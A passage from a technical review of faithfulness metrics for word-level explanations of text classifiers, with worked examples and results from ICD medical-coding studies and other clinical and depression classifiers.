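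*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on what replaces the removed features. Its examples are images, where the replacement may be noise or a filled-in background. Researchers working with text must similarly choose whether to mask the removed tokens, delete them or fill in new ones.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines SHAP scores for features inside a model, rather than for input words, and reports that two criteria disagree. Scores computed for individual inputs predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than global scores did. They were not reliably better at predicting its importance, and in one part of the model the global scores were better. The evidence is tentative because most of the study's associations between scores and effects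 disappeared after correction for the number of tests.

### A reversal with three cues

Metrics can disagree even when there is no noise and the model is completely known. Suppose a fraud classifier receives "Account suspended, please verify immediately". The words "suspended" and "verify" add 0.6 to the output whether one or both are present. The word "immediately" adds 0.3, so the full message scores 0.9. With none of the three words, the output is 0.

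| Rationale | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "suspended" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "immediately" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "suspended", "verify" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "suspended", "immediately" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

Among the one-word rationales, "immediately" has the better comprehensiveness, because removing "suspended" changes nothing while "verify" is still there. But "suspended" has the better (lower) sufficiency, because it preserves more of the output on its own. The best two-word rationale also depends on the metric. The interchangeable words "suspended" and "verify" are best on comprehensiveness, while "suspended" and "immediately" are best on sufficiency. All of these figures are exact, so measurement error can't explain the disagreement.

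Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the set of words in a rationale. Two other metrics also test the sizes of the attribution scores. Infidelity treats the scores as a prediction of how far the output will fall when the input changes:

infidelity = average of [Σ φ_i·I_i − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here φ_i is the score of word i, and I is a change drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. In the fraud message, I_i is 1 for a removed cue and 0 for the others. Lower infidelity is better, and it is zero if the scores predict every fall exactly.

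Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of n words. For each set, it sums the words' scores and measures the fall in the model's output. It then computes Pearson's r between these two quantities across the sets. A value of 1 means the fall rises linearly with the total score. Unlike infidelity, faithfulness correlation doesn't penalise scores that are all twice as large as they should be.

The table shows both metrics for two sets of scores for the words "suspended", "verify" and "immediately" in the fraud message. Occlusion gives them 0, 0 and 0.3 respectively, while Shapley values give each word 0.3.

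| Scores | Infidelity, one word removed | Infidelity, two removed | Correlation, one removed | Correlation, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.06 | undefined | undefined |

Occlusion performs perfectly when the test removes one word at a time, because occlusion computes its scores the same way. When the test removes two words, its scores imply no fall for the interchangeable pair, but removing that pair causes the largest fall. Occlusion's infidelity is then twice that of the Shapley values, and its correlation drops from the best possible value to the worst. The correlation for the Shapley values is undefined because the three scores are equal. A metric's name doesn't fully specify the test, so researchers also have to report which changes they made to the input.

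Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each conflict with the other two. They construct a four-input model and three explanations of the same output, and a different explanation scores best on each metric.

### Grading the metrics

When metrics disagree, one response is to ask which is most reliable. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) opens by comparing four explanations of a classifier's decision on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first on the share of words that had to be removed to change the decision. Occlusion's had the opposite ranks.

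They measured each metric's diagnosticity, the probability that the metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. To estimate it, they drew 8,000 pairs for each model and dataset. One explanation in each pair came from LIME, occlusion, the gradient or integrated gradients, and the other consisted of random scores. The table gives averages for BERT over three datasets, along with the number of model runs per explanation.

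| Metric | Diagnosticity | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: correlation between scores and probability as words are restored | 73.3% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Correlation between scores and the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 87 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 1 |

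The last figure is low because removing one word rarely changes the decision. When the decision stays the same, both explanations get the same score, which Chan and colleagues count as a failure. They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high diagnosticity and require few model runs.

Diagnosticity relies on explanations that are supposed to be faithful, but nobody knows whether they are. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that an explanation computed from the model is very likely to be better than random scores. They prove that the error in diagnosticity is small if this assumption rarely fails, but they can't measure how often it fails. If a fifth of the computed explanations were no better than random, even a perfect metric would score only about 90 percent. Some of the explanations are probably poor, because the pool includes gradients averaged over the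 embedding, which found fewer than half of the planted shortcuts in Bastings and colleagues' test on BERT.

The yardstick may also favour metrics that resemble the methods, as comprehensiveness resembles occlusion. Separating explanations from random scores is also easy, and a metric that does so may still not show which of two good explanations is better. Chan and colleagues suggest testing metrics on simple models with known explanations. That would help, but the metrics still disagree in the three-cue example, where the model is known.

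### Choosing a metric by its purpose

Shanklin and colleagues argue that asking which metric is most accurate is often the wrong question. In their analysis, every metric of this kind depends on three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They express eight published metrics in terms of these choices, including the five below.

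| Metric | Altered input | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Text without the rationale | Large fall | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | Small fall | One comparison |
| AOPC | Texts with more and more top-ranked words removed | Large falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Texts with changes from a chosen distribution | Falls that match the scores' predictions | Average squared error |
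| Faithfulness correlation | Texts with random sets of n words removed | Larger falls for sets with higher scores | Correlation |

Defining faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour leaves these choices open, because accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim and a highlighted word doesn't state one. Highlighting "suspended" could mean that the classifier would have given a lower score without the word, which is false in the example, or that the word is enough for a high score, which is true. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever chooses a metric should justify it by how the explanation will be used, including any rules about what the explanation must disclose and why.

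An analyst who wants to know which single word a fraudster could drop to lower the score needs a test that removes one word at a time. An employee who has to show a customer a short excerpt that was enough to trigger the alert needs a sufficiency test, which checks whether the excerpt alone produces the alert.

The three-cue classifier performs one fixed computation, yet its exact occlusion scores and exact Shapley values differ because they measure different effects of each word. This is a counterexample to the main alternative account, which treats disagreement as measurement error and assumes that all the metrics imperfectly measure the same quantity. It also contradicts a similar view of explanation methods from Jukić and colleagues, who say that one model has one true ranking. Sarpong and Commey likewise consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two differing explanations is correct.

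Measurement error is still a good explanation for disagreement between two methods meant to estimate the same quantity. Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, but their average τ across five datasets was only about 0.09 in Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT. Unless the two implementations represented missing words differently, at least one must be a poor approximation. Sampling noise in LIME and too few steps in integrated gradients also cause errors, but more computation reduces them. Differences that persist are more likely to come from the methods' definitions. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what replaces a removed word, could be considered either part of the definition or a source of error.

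If several metrics are legitimate, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, a company could try them all and report the one that makes its explanations look best. Requiring the company to justify its choice limits this risk, especially if it has to do so before seeing the results. But the way an explanation will be used doesn't always determine which choice is right. In their case study of US lending notices, Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for one choice and leave another open. Their framework covers only tests that alter the input to a fixed model, so it doesn't include ROAR, which retrains the model.

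### Impossibility results

There is also mathematical evidence that no single score can serve every purpose. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

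Suppose two models, f(x) = x² and g(x) = 3x − 2x², each take one numerical input, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so a method that satisfies completeness must give the input a score of 1 in each case. But raising x slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g. A user can't tell which will happen from the score alone, but can from the gradients at x = 1, which are 2 for f and −1 for g.

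Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any score can occur with any behaviour near the actual input, provided that the class of possible models is flexible enough and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks generally meet the first condition. Suppose a user has a rule that predicts from the score whether the output will rise or fall. If the rule is right at least 80 percent of the time for every model whose output rises, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 20 percent of the time for models whose output falls. A rule that ignored the score and answered "rise" at random 80 percent of the time would do equally well.

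This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered average performance. For a simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained neural networks on tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying inputs the model was sensitive to. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

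The theorem doesn't transfer directly to removing words, because a word is either present or absent, and removing it takes the input all the way to the baseline. The theorem is more relevant to small changes in an embedding. But the earlier two-cue fraud classifiers show a similar loss of information with words, since their Shapley values were identical even though removing a cue had different effects.

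The theorem shows that a correct division of the output may not answer a question about what would happen if the input changed, which supports Shanklin and colleagues' insistence on stating the purpose first. It doesn't show that SHAP divides up the output incorrectly. Nor does it show that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable across retraining and complete all at once, and it includes a computer-checked version of the proof. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose "metformin" and "insulin" nearly always appear together in the training notes. One training run may produce a model that relies more on "metformin", and another an equally accurate model that relies more on "insulin". A faithful ranking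 that orders the two words would have to change between the models, so it would not be stable. Leaving the words tied is the only way to avoid this, but it makes the ranking incomplete. A hospital that wants the same explanation after every retraining may therefore have to report such words as a group.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what would change a prediction by running the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs instead of inferring the answer from attribution scores. Eight runs cover every combination of the three cues in the fraud message and reveal that "suspended" and "verify" are interchangeable, which neither set of three scores could show. The number of combinations doubles with each extra word, so for a long document someone first has to decide which changes matter.

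## Medical coding of hospital notes

After a hospital stay, a medical coder translates the patient's record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which the hospital needs for billing and statistics. The American version of ICD-10 has about 69,000 diagnosis codes and 82,000 procedure codes (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023, *MDACE*). The notes in one dataset average about 2,000 words (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025, *The Anatomy of Evidence*). A discharge summary, the note that describes the whole stay, typically receives around 15 codes.

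Software can suggest the codes, but the coder has to find the passage that supports each suggestion before accepting it. A word-level explanation could point to that passage. Most coding models use label-wise attention, which gives each code its own heat map. Researchers have usually presented these maps as the explanation without comparing them with other explanation methods.

### Two datasets with marked evidence

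Two public datasets record which passages support each code. Both draw on MIMIC, a database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For MDACE, professional coders marked 3,934 passages, averaging about two tokens each, in the records of 302 admissions. To save time, they marked only enough text to justify each code, so if a note mentions hypertension five times, they may have marked one mention. An explanation that highlights another mention counts as wrong, although a coder would accept it. A second team marked all the evidence it could find, but only for 52 of the admissions.

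MDACE's codes often differ from the ones classifiers learn from. Cheng and colleagues had the coders code each record from scratch, with the hospital's original codes available for reference. The coders confirmed only 45 percent of the original codes and added about 3.5 per admission. More than a third of the admissions had no operative notes, which accounts for a third of the unconfirmed codes. Coding rules have also changed since the hospital assigned its codes.

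Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, checked the predictions of PLM-ICD, a transformer trained on the hospital's codes, against the original labels and MDACE's labels for the same notes. Of the eight codes the model ranked highest for each note, 78 percent were correct by the original labels but only 55 percent by MDACE's. Researchers who use MDACE therefore often have to explain codes to which the model gives a low probability.

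Li and colleagues created RD-IV-10 to avoid this mismatch. Their annotators received 150 discharge summaries with the codes already assigned, and marked all the text that supported each code. The table gives their comparison of the two datasets, in which they count the second MDACE team's 52 records separately.

| | MDACE | RD-IV-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 354 | 150 |
| Codes per record | 11.6 | 14.8 |
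| Marked passages per record | 14.1 | 35.9 |
| Tokens per passage | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Average overlap with the original codes | 37% | 93% |

The overlap in RD-IV-10 is below 100 percent because the annotators found no supporting text for about 8 percent of the codes. Li and colleagues attribute these unsupported codes mostly to hospital coding errors. The most frequent was the code for a personal history of nicotine dependence. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to predict the code from indirect cues, and a faithful explanation would then highlight words that no expert would mark.

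Experts also disagree about evidence. When a second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 of the RD-IV-10 notes, the two annotators' tokens had an overlap F1 of 53. This score combines precision, the share of one annotator's tokens that the other also marked, with recall, the share of the other's tokens that the first marked. An explanation method with an overlap F1 of 40 is therefore only 13 points below the agreement between human annotators on these notes. On MDACE, agreement was low on the first three records, partly because the coders had marked the same evidence in different places, and became nearly perfect after they discussed their differences.

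### Multiplying attention by gradients

Joakim Edin, who also led the work on normalised AOPC, compared attention with other methods on MDACE. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, used a modified PLM-ICD with 131 million parameters. Its encoder had learned from medical papers and clinical notes, and a final attention layer had one learned query per code. They trained it in five ways:

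- Ordinary training used only the correct codes.
- Evidence supervision also penalised attention weights that differed from the marked passages in 181 training notes.
- Input gradient regularisation penalised large gradients of the training loss with respect to the embeddings, to make the model less sensitive to irrelevant words.
- Projected gradient descent searched for the small change to the embeddings that increased the loss most, and trained the model on the changed input as well as the original.
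- Token masking looked for a mask that hid about 90 percent of the input without changing the predictions much, then trained the model to give the same output with and without it.

They repeated each scheme with ten random seeds, which produced 50 models. All five schemes predicted codes about equally well.

Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and input times gradient often made different mistakes, so they multiplied the two scores. They call the result AttInGrad:

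score_i = A_i · ‖x_i ⊙ ∂f/∂x_i‖

Here A_i is the attention weight on position i for the code, x_i is the token's embedding and f is the model's output for the code. The second factor is the norm of input times gradient. Suppose a comma has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient factor of 0.02, while "metformin" has 0.20 and 0.40. Attention alone ranks the comma first, but AttInGrad ranks "metformin" first, with a score of 0.08 against 0.006 for the comma. The scores can't be negative and don't add up to the output, so they are useful only as a ranking.

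The table shows results for the models with ordinary training, averaged over ten seeds. For the overlap F1, the researchers chose a cut-off score for each method on separate notes with marked evidence. An explanation is empty if no token reaches the cut-off. The deletion tests mask or keep up to 100 top-ranked tokens and measure the average fraction of the code's probability lost.

| Method | Overlap F1 | Empty | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
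|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 | 64.7% | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Attention | 36.6 | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 5.2% | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 | 9.1% | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |

AttInGrad beat attention on all four measures. Every method beat the random ranking by a wide margin in the deletion tests. Masking up to 100 random tokens barely affected the probability, while masking the tokens with the most attention reduced it by 82 percent on average. These results support attention much more strongly than the tests on short reviews did, at least in a model that computes separate attention weights for each code.

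AttInGrad did better than the gradient methods on comprehensiveness but slightly worse on sufficiency, so the comparison between them is less clear. Sufficiency matters more to a coder who wants a short excerpt that justifies a code. However, the gradient methods overlapped less than AttInGrad with the passages coders had marked.

Many of the empty explanations were for codes the model had failed to predict. For correctly predicted codes, 9.1 percent of explanations were empty with attention and 0.2 percent with AttInGrad. Coders would normally see explanations only for codes the software suggests, so averages over all codes make attention look worse than it would in use.

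The training scheme mattered less than the explanation method, as the overlap F1 scores show.

| Training | Attention | Input times gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 31.6 | 41.5 |
| Evidence supervision | 42.2 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
| Input gradient regularisation | 37.7 | 33.0 | 41.2 |
| Projected gradient descent | 35.4 | 31.4 | 39.3 |
| Token masking | 37.0 | 33.1 | 41.9 |

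Edin and colleagues emphasise that token masking with AttInGrad (41.9) nearly matches evidence supervision with attention (42.2), without training on marked passages. But AttInGrad scored 41.5 with ordinary training, so token masking added only 0.4 points. Beckh and colleagues also point out that choosing the cut-off still required some marked passages.

They also compare deletion scores between models. Sufficiency was 0.42 for attention with evidence supervision and 0.18 for AttInGrad with token masking, which they present as an advantage of their approach. But they criticise two earlier studies for comparing AOPC across models, and the same objection applies here. With evidence supervision, sufficiency got worse for every method except rollout (for input times gradient, it went from 0.17 to 0.26). This may only be because the models came to rely on more words.

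### Why attention falls on punctuation

Attention's overlap F1 varied considerably between training runs. With ordinary training, its standard deviation across the ten seeds was 5.3 points, compared with 3.2 for AttInGrad and 1.2 for input times gradient. Edin and colleagues estimate that attention and AttInGrad varied about three times as much as the gradient methods. A hospital that trains one model and checks its attention maps could get an unusually good or bad result by chance.

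Much of the variation involved tokens without letters or digits, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks. These make up 32 percent of the tokens in the test notes but only 6 percent of those in the marked passages. In some training runs, they were often among the five tokens with the most attention. Runs where this happened more often had lower overlap F1 and comprehensiveness.

Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about nearby words at these uninformative positions, and the final attention layer then retrieves it. Training rewards correct codes regardless of where the model stores information, so the location could differ between seeds. If information about "metformin" ends up at the position of a comma, the heat map highlights the comma. Masking the comma would have little effect on the prediction, because "metformin" would still be in the note.

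Setting the scores of all punctuation tokens to zero raised the overlap F1 of attention from 36.5 to 40.2 and that of AttInGrad from 41.5 to 42.4. This narrowed the gap between the two methods from 5.0 to 2.2 points, so more than half of AttInGrad's advantage comes from removing punctuation.

This check doesn't show whether the encoder stores information at punctuation marks. Kobayashi and colleagues' finding about BERT suggests that punctuation may instead receive large weights but contribute little because its vectors are short. Measuring the vectors at these positions would help to decide between the two possibilities.

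The results for evidence supervision are consistent with the storage hypothesis. Supervision raised overlap F1 by 5.6 points for attention but by only 0.4 for input times gradient. If the model had learned to use better evidence, both methods should have improved. Edin and colleagues conclude that supervision probably corrects a weakness of attention as an explanation and does little to change which words the model uses.

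### Deleting words and counting correct codes

Li and colleagues ran deletion tests on three coding models that use label-wise attention: CAML, a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of text; LAAT, a BiLSTM; and PLM-ICD, a transformer. They either removed the tokens with the most attention or kept only those tokens, then measured how well the model still assigned codes. The table gives precision at 8 (the percentage of the eight highest-ranked codes that are correct) on MIMIC-III notes with the full set of codes.

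| Model | Full note | Top 200 tokens kept | Top 200 tokens removed | Top 2,000 tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 70.8 | 45.7 | 33.0 | 14.4 |
| LAAT | 74.4 | 65.6 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| PLM-ICD | 73.1 | 66.9 | 45.7 | 21.0 |

Removing 200 tokens reduced LAAT's precision by 71 percent and CAML's by 53 percent, but PLM-ICD's by only 38 percent. PLM-ICD's attention therefore scores worst of the three on comprehensiveness, but Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the smaller drop, by making PLM-ICD better at using whatever text remains.

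The sufficiency results support their view. PLM-ICD kept 92 percent of its precision with just the 200 most-attended tokens, the best result of the three, so those tokens contain useful evidence. Repeated evidence would also produce high sufficiency with a small loss after deletion, as in the fraud message where either of two words is enough. Hospital notes do contain repeated evidence. The annotators of RD-IV-10 marked an average of 2.4 passages per code.

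Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because all three models received the same notes and LAAT's precision still collapsed. The marked passages for a code in RD-IV-10 add up to only about 13 tokens, so a good ranking of 200 tokens has room for every mention. If PLM-ICD recovered the code from another mention, its attention must have ranked that mention too low. PLM-ICD may also have used indirect evidence, such as drugs and related illnesses, that is spread too widely for 200 tokens to cover.

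Part of the difference between the models is unrelated to attention. Removing 2,000 tokens leaves most notes almost empty, yet PLM-ICD still has a precision of 21.0, against 8.6 for LAAT. PLM-ICD probably defaults to predicting common codes. Removing 200 tokens causes 80 percent of the total fall in precision between the full and nearly empty notes for LAAT, 67 percent for CAML and 53 percent for PLM-ICD. Comparing these shares keeps the models in the same order but narrows the gaps between them.

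Deletion also affects precision less than it affects probability. Suppose a correct code's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.16, while the wrong codes below the top eight stay under 0.05. The code has lost 82 percent of its probability, but it is still in the top eight, so precision doesn't change. This may be why Edin and colleagues measured such large effects of masking on a model closely related to PLM-ICD.

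PLM-ICD's attention seems to highlight enough evidence for many codes, but not all of it. The study trained each model once and had no random baseline, so it can't show how much precision PLM-ICD would lose from removing 200 random tokens. Removing the passages that experts marked would be another useful control. If PLM-ICD's precision held up, the model would have to be using other evidence.

### How closely attention matches expert evidence

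On 64 of the RD-IV-10 notes, Li and colleagues found very little overlap between attention and the marked evidence, with an F1 of 3.1 for CAML, 5.0 for LAAT and 4.3 for PLM-ICD. They conclude that these explanations don't align with human ones. That seems to contradict the F1 of 36.6 for attention on MDACE.

The contradiction probably comes mostly from the number of tokens selected. PLM-ICD's rationales contained about 174,000 tokens, while the experts had marked about 12,500. Even if the rationales had included every marked token, their F1 would have been only 13, because most of the selected tokens would still have been wrong. Edin and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the cut-off that gave the best F1. When Li and colleagues kept only 50 tokens per code, in a version of the task limited to the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's F1 rose to 9.5.

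The length of PLM-ICD's attention rationales only partly explains their poor match with the marked tokens, because they still missed 68 percent of those tokens. The researchers also prompted Gemini 2 Flash, a language model that Google has since replaced, to quote the passages supporting each code. It found 51 percent of the marked tokens while selecting about a sixth as many tokens as PLM-ICD, and its F1 was 30.1. Gemini's passages can help a coder check whether a code is justified, but they aren't evidence of why PLM-ICD suggested it, because Gemini had no access to PLM-ICD's computation.

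Li and colleagues also trained PLM-ICD to focus its attention on the passages Gemini selected. With 50 tokens, the overlap F1 rose only from 9.5 to 10.6, and coding performance hardly changed.

### Matches that are useful to a coder

A coder may not need an exact match, since a highlight a few words away from the evidence still shows where to look. Beckh and colleagues therefore sorted AttInGrad explanations into five groups. An exact match contains the same tokens as the marked evidence. A proximate match includes at least one token from every marked passage, and any extra tokens lie within ten tokens of the evidence. A partial match has some correct tokens but fails one of these conditions. The last two groups are explanations with no correct tokens and empty explanations.

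Beckh and colleagues applied this to two of the 50 models that Edin's team had trained, one with evidence supervision and one with input gradient regularisation. In about 80 percent of 586 test cases, the supervised model's explanation contained at least one correct token. Two of the researchers then compared the wording in the remaining cases and judged that about half of the explanations had the same meaning as the marked evidence. Many coders would presumably accept another mention of the same diagnosis. These figures are favourable, though, because the researchers chose the training runs with the best explanation scores, and AttInGrad's results vary between runs.

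In one of the remaining errors, neither model highlighted the relevant tokens in "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which breaks into nine tokens when written in capitals. Sometimes a model highlighted only "pirin" in "aspirin", which software could fix by extending highlights to whole words. The models also tended to highlight repeated mentions of the same evidence, such as "hypertension" in four places, where the coders had marked fewer.

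Other highlights are harder to judge because, for some codes, the models highlighted a drug as well as the diagnosis, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles", or a related condition, such as "anxiety" with "depression". Beckh and colleagues warn that a drug may treat several diseases and shouldn't be the main justification for a code. A coder therefore has good reason to reject the drug as evidence, but the classifier may well have used it. Removing such highlights would make the explanation more plausible but possibly less faithful.

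Overlap scores and match groups leave out the codes that a model wrongly suggests, because nobody has marked evidence for those codes. An unfaithful explanation could do the most harm in these cases, since it may lead a coder to accept a wrong code, as Edin and colleagues warn. Deletion tests need no marked evidence, so researchers could also run them on wrong suggestions. Beckh and colleagues recommend that studies at least report how many wrong suggestions they leave out.

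### What testing costs on a long note

Long notes make some explanation methods impractical. Edin and colleagues needed about 45 minutes on an A100 GPU to explain a single note with LIME or KernelSHAP, so they tried these methods on only one of their 50 models. Despite the extra computing time, LIME's overlap F1 was 36.1 and KernelSHAP's was 21.5, compared with 39.9 for AttInGrad on the same model.

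Normalised AOPC, which rescales a deletion score to the range possible for that model and text, would allow fair comparisons between the five training schemes. But its search for the limits takes about B × N² runs of the model, where B is the beam size and N is the number of tokens. For one code in a 2,000-token note, a beam size of 5 gives:

5 × 2,000² = 20 million runs

The search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text, or roughly 2,200 runs per second. If a run takes four times as long on a note four times the length, 20 million runs take about ten hours. One run produces probabilities for all the codes, but the search follows a different deletion order for each code, so most runs for one code can't be reused for the next. The table compares this search with tests that need fewer runs, assuming the same speed.

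| Test for one code in a 2,000-token note | Model runs | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AOPC, one token at a time | 2,000 | 4 seconds |
| Normalised AOPC, beam size 5 | 20 million | 10 hours |
| Normalised AOPC over the first 100 deletions | 2 million | 1 hour |
| Normalised AOPC, deleting blocks of 20 tokens | 50,000 | 1.5 minutes |

MDACE's test set has 61 notes with about 14 codes each. Finding the limits for all of these codes would take one GPU about a year. The limits apply to only one model, so repeating this for all 50 models would take about 50 years of GPU time. These estimates may be too low, because notes with repeated diagnoses may need a wider search. A beam size of 1,000, which some news classifiers needed, would raise the time for one code to nearly three months.

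Deleting tokens in blocks makes the test computationally practical, but a block of 20 tokens may contain both the evidence and unrelated text, so the test can no longer show whether a method picked the right word. That loss of detail may be acceptable for a coder who only needs to be directed to the right sentence.

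## Other clinical text and what clinicians need

A medical coder can check a highlighted diagnosis against the note, but a doctor who is warned that a patient may die within 30 days often has no single passage to check, because the risk depends on the whole record. Outside coding, researchers have explained classifiers of cancer reports, published trials, applications for care, social media posts and intensive-care notes. Some ran deletion tests, while others only showed lists of highlighted words.

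### Experts' passages in cancer reports

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, studied human rationales using 128,649 pathology reports, each labelled with one of 69 primary cancer sites. Specialists had highlighted 99,125 passages to justify the labels. The passages average 14 words, about 4 percent of a report.

The same encoder, tested on complete reports, reached 88.5 percent accuracy after training on full reports, 88.1 percent after training on reports with the highlighted passages cut out, and 80.1 percent after training on the passages alone. Pathology reports evidently contain plenty of useful information outside those passages, so a classifier may not depend on the words an expert would choose.

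Metzner and colleagues also added the passages to the training data and tried to use sufficiency to select good ones. On their reversed scale, a score of 0.817 means that the predicted class's probability falls by 0.183 when only the passage remains. The table gives macro-F1 for two versions of the encoder.

| Added to the training reports | Standard encoder | Encoder with phrase-level attention |
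|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| All 96,679 passages | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Passages scoring above 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Passages scoring above 0.817 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| 96,679 more reports | 0.611 | 0.625 |

The strict filter helped one encoder and hurt the other, and extra reports worked better than any set of passages. Sufficiency therefore did not reliably predict which passages would improve training. Usefulness for training is separate from faithfulness, since a passage can be enough to reproduce a prediction and still do little to improve a new model.

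### Deletion tests on trials and care applications

Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, measured the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations, though on published research rather than patient notes. Their encoder classified clinical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. They explained 200 of its predictions with Partition SHAP, integrated gradients and GPT-4o. GPT-4o chose which tokens to mask, received the classifier's new outputs and then scored each token.

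SHAP had an AOPC of 0.222 and integrated gradients 0.225, while GPT-4o scored between 0.025 and 0.029, depending on the prompt. All the methods explained the same classifier on the same texts, so the gap is good evidence that GPT-4o explained it poorly. But without a random ranking for comparison, we can't tell whether GPT-4o did better than chance.

The near tie between SHAP and integrated gradients is harder to interpret. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.37, so two explanations with almost the same AOPC often emphasised different words. AOPC is also an average over all the steps of removing positively and negatively scored tokens separately. Removing positive tokens had a much larger effect, so a method can raise its AOPC simply by giving more tokens a positive score. A further complication for integrated gradients is that the classifier already gave the baseline of padding tokens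 an 11.7 percent probability of being rigorous.

In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) trained a German clinical encoder on 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits. They then removed tokens in the order given by attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and a random ranking. Relevance propagation made the F1 score for predicting the level of care fall fastest by a wide margin, with integrated gradients second.

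They then combined the explanations into lists of typical phrases for each area of life, such as mobility. One of the researchers rated the top phrases and judged 87 percent of those from integrated gradients to be correctly assigned, against 86 percent for relevance propagation. But deleting words in order of their combined integrated gradients scores had about the same effect as deleting them in random order. The explanations were therefore plausible to a person but not faithful, because the scores were nearly useless for predicting which words would change the classifier's output.

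### Depression classifiers with added checks

Many mental-health studies show only a word cloud, but two from 2026 went further. In *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026) classified Reddit posts as at risk or not, with labels taken from the communities where people posted. They removed the 1, 3, 5 or 10 tokens with the highest SHAP values and found that the fall in the model's confidence correlated at 0.89 with the sum of those values. They concluded that the explanations were faithful.

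The check is close to circular because SHAP values estimate how the output changes when words are missing, so their sums should predict the effect of removing words. A high correlation shows that the approximation worked reasonably well, but it is little evidence that SHAP identified the best words.

The correlation may also be high simply because removing more words raises both the sum of their scores and the fall in confidence, however the words are ranked. Suppose a useless method gives every word a score of 0.05, and removing 1, 3, 5 and 10 arbitrary words lowers the confidence by 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.20. The summed scores are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.50, and their correlation with the falls is 0.997. If Karthiga and colleagues pooled their four settings, as their description suggests, some of the 0.89 comes from this effect. Comparing different sets of words of the same size would avoid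 it.

They also report a correlation of 0.94 between the SHAP values of the top 20 tokens across ten training runs. This suggests that the explanations are stable, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful. The prominent words, such as "hopeless" and "never", fit psychological theories of depression, which supports the explanations' plausibility. The classifier also draws on similar posts, so the words of one post are only part of its input.

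Islam, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection*. They combined four transformers, explained the ensemble's predictions with LIME and summarised how much the predicted probability fell as they masked the top-ranked tokens.

| Check on LIME | Emotions | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score, top 5 tokens masked | 0.13 | 0.11 |
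| Deletion score, top 10 tokens masked | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Top 10 deleted instead of masked | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 replaced with an unknown-word token | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Overlap of top 10 tokens between LIME runs | 0.66 | 0.68 |

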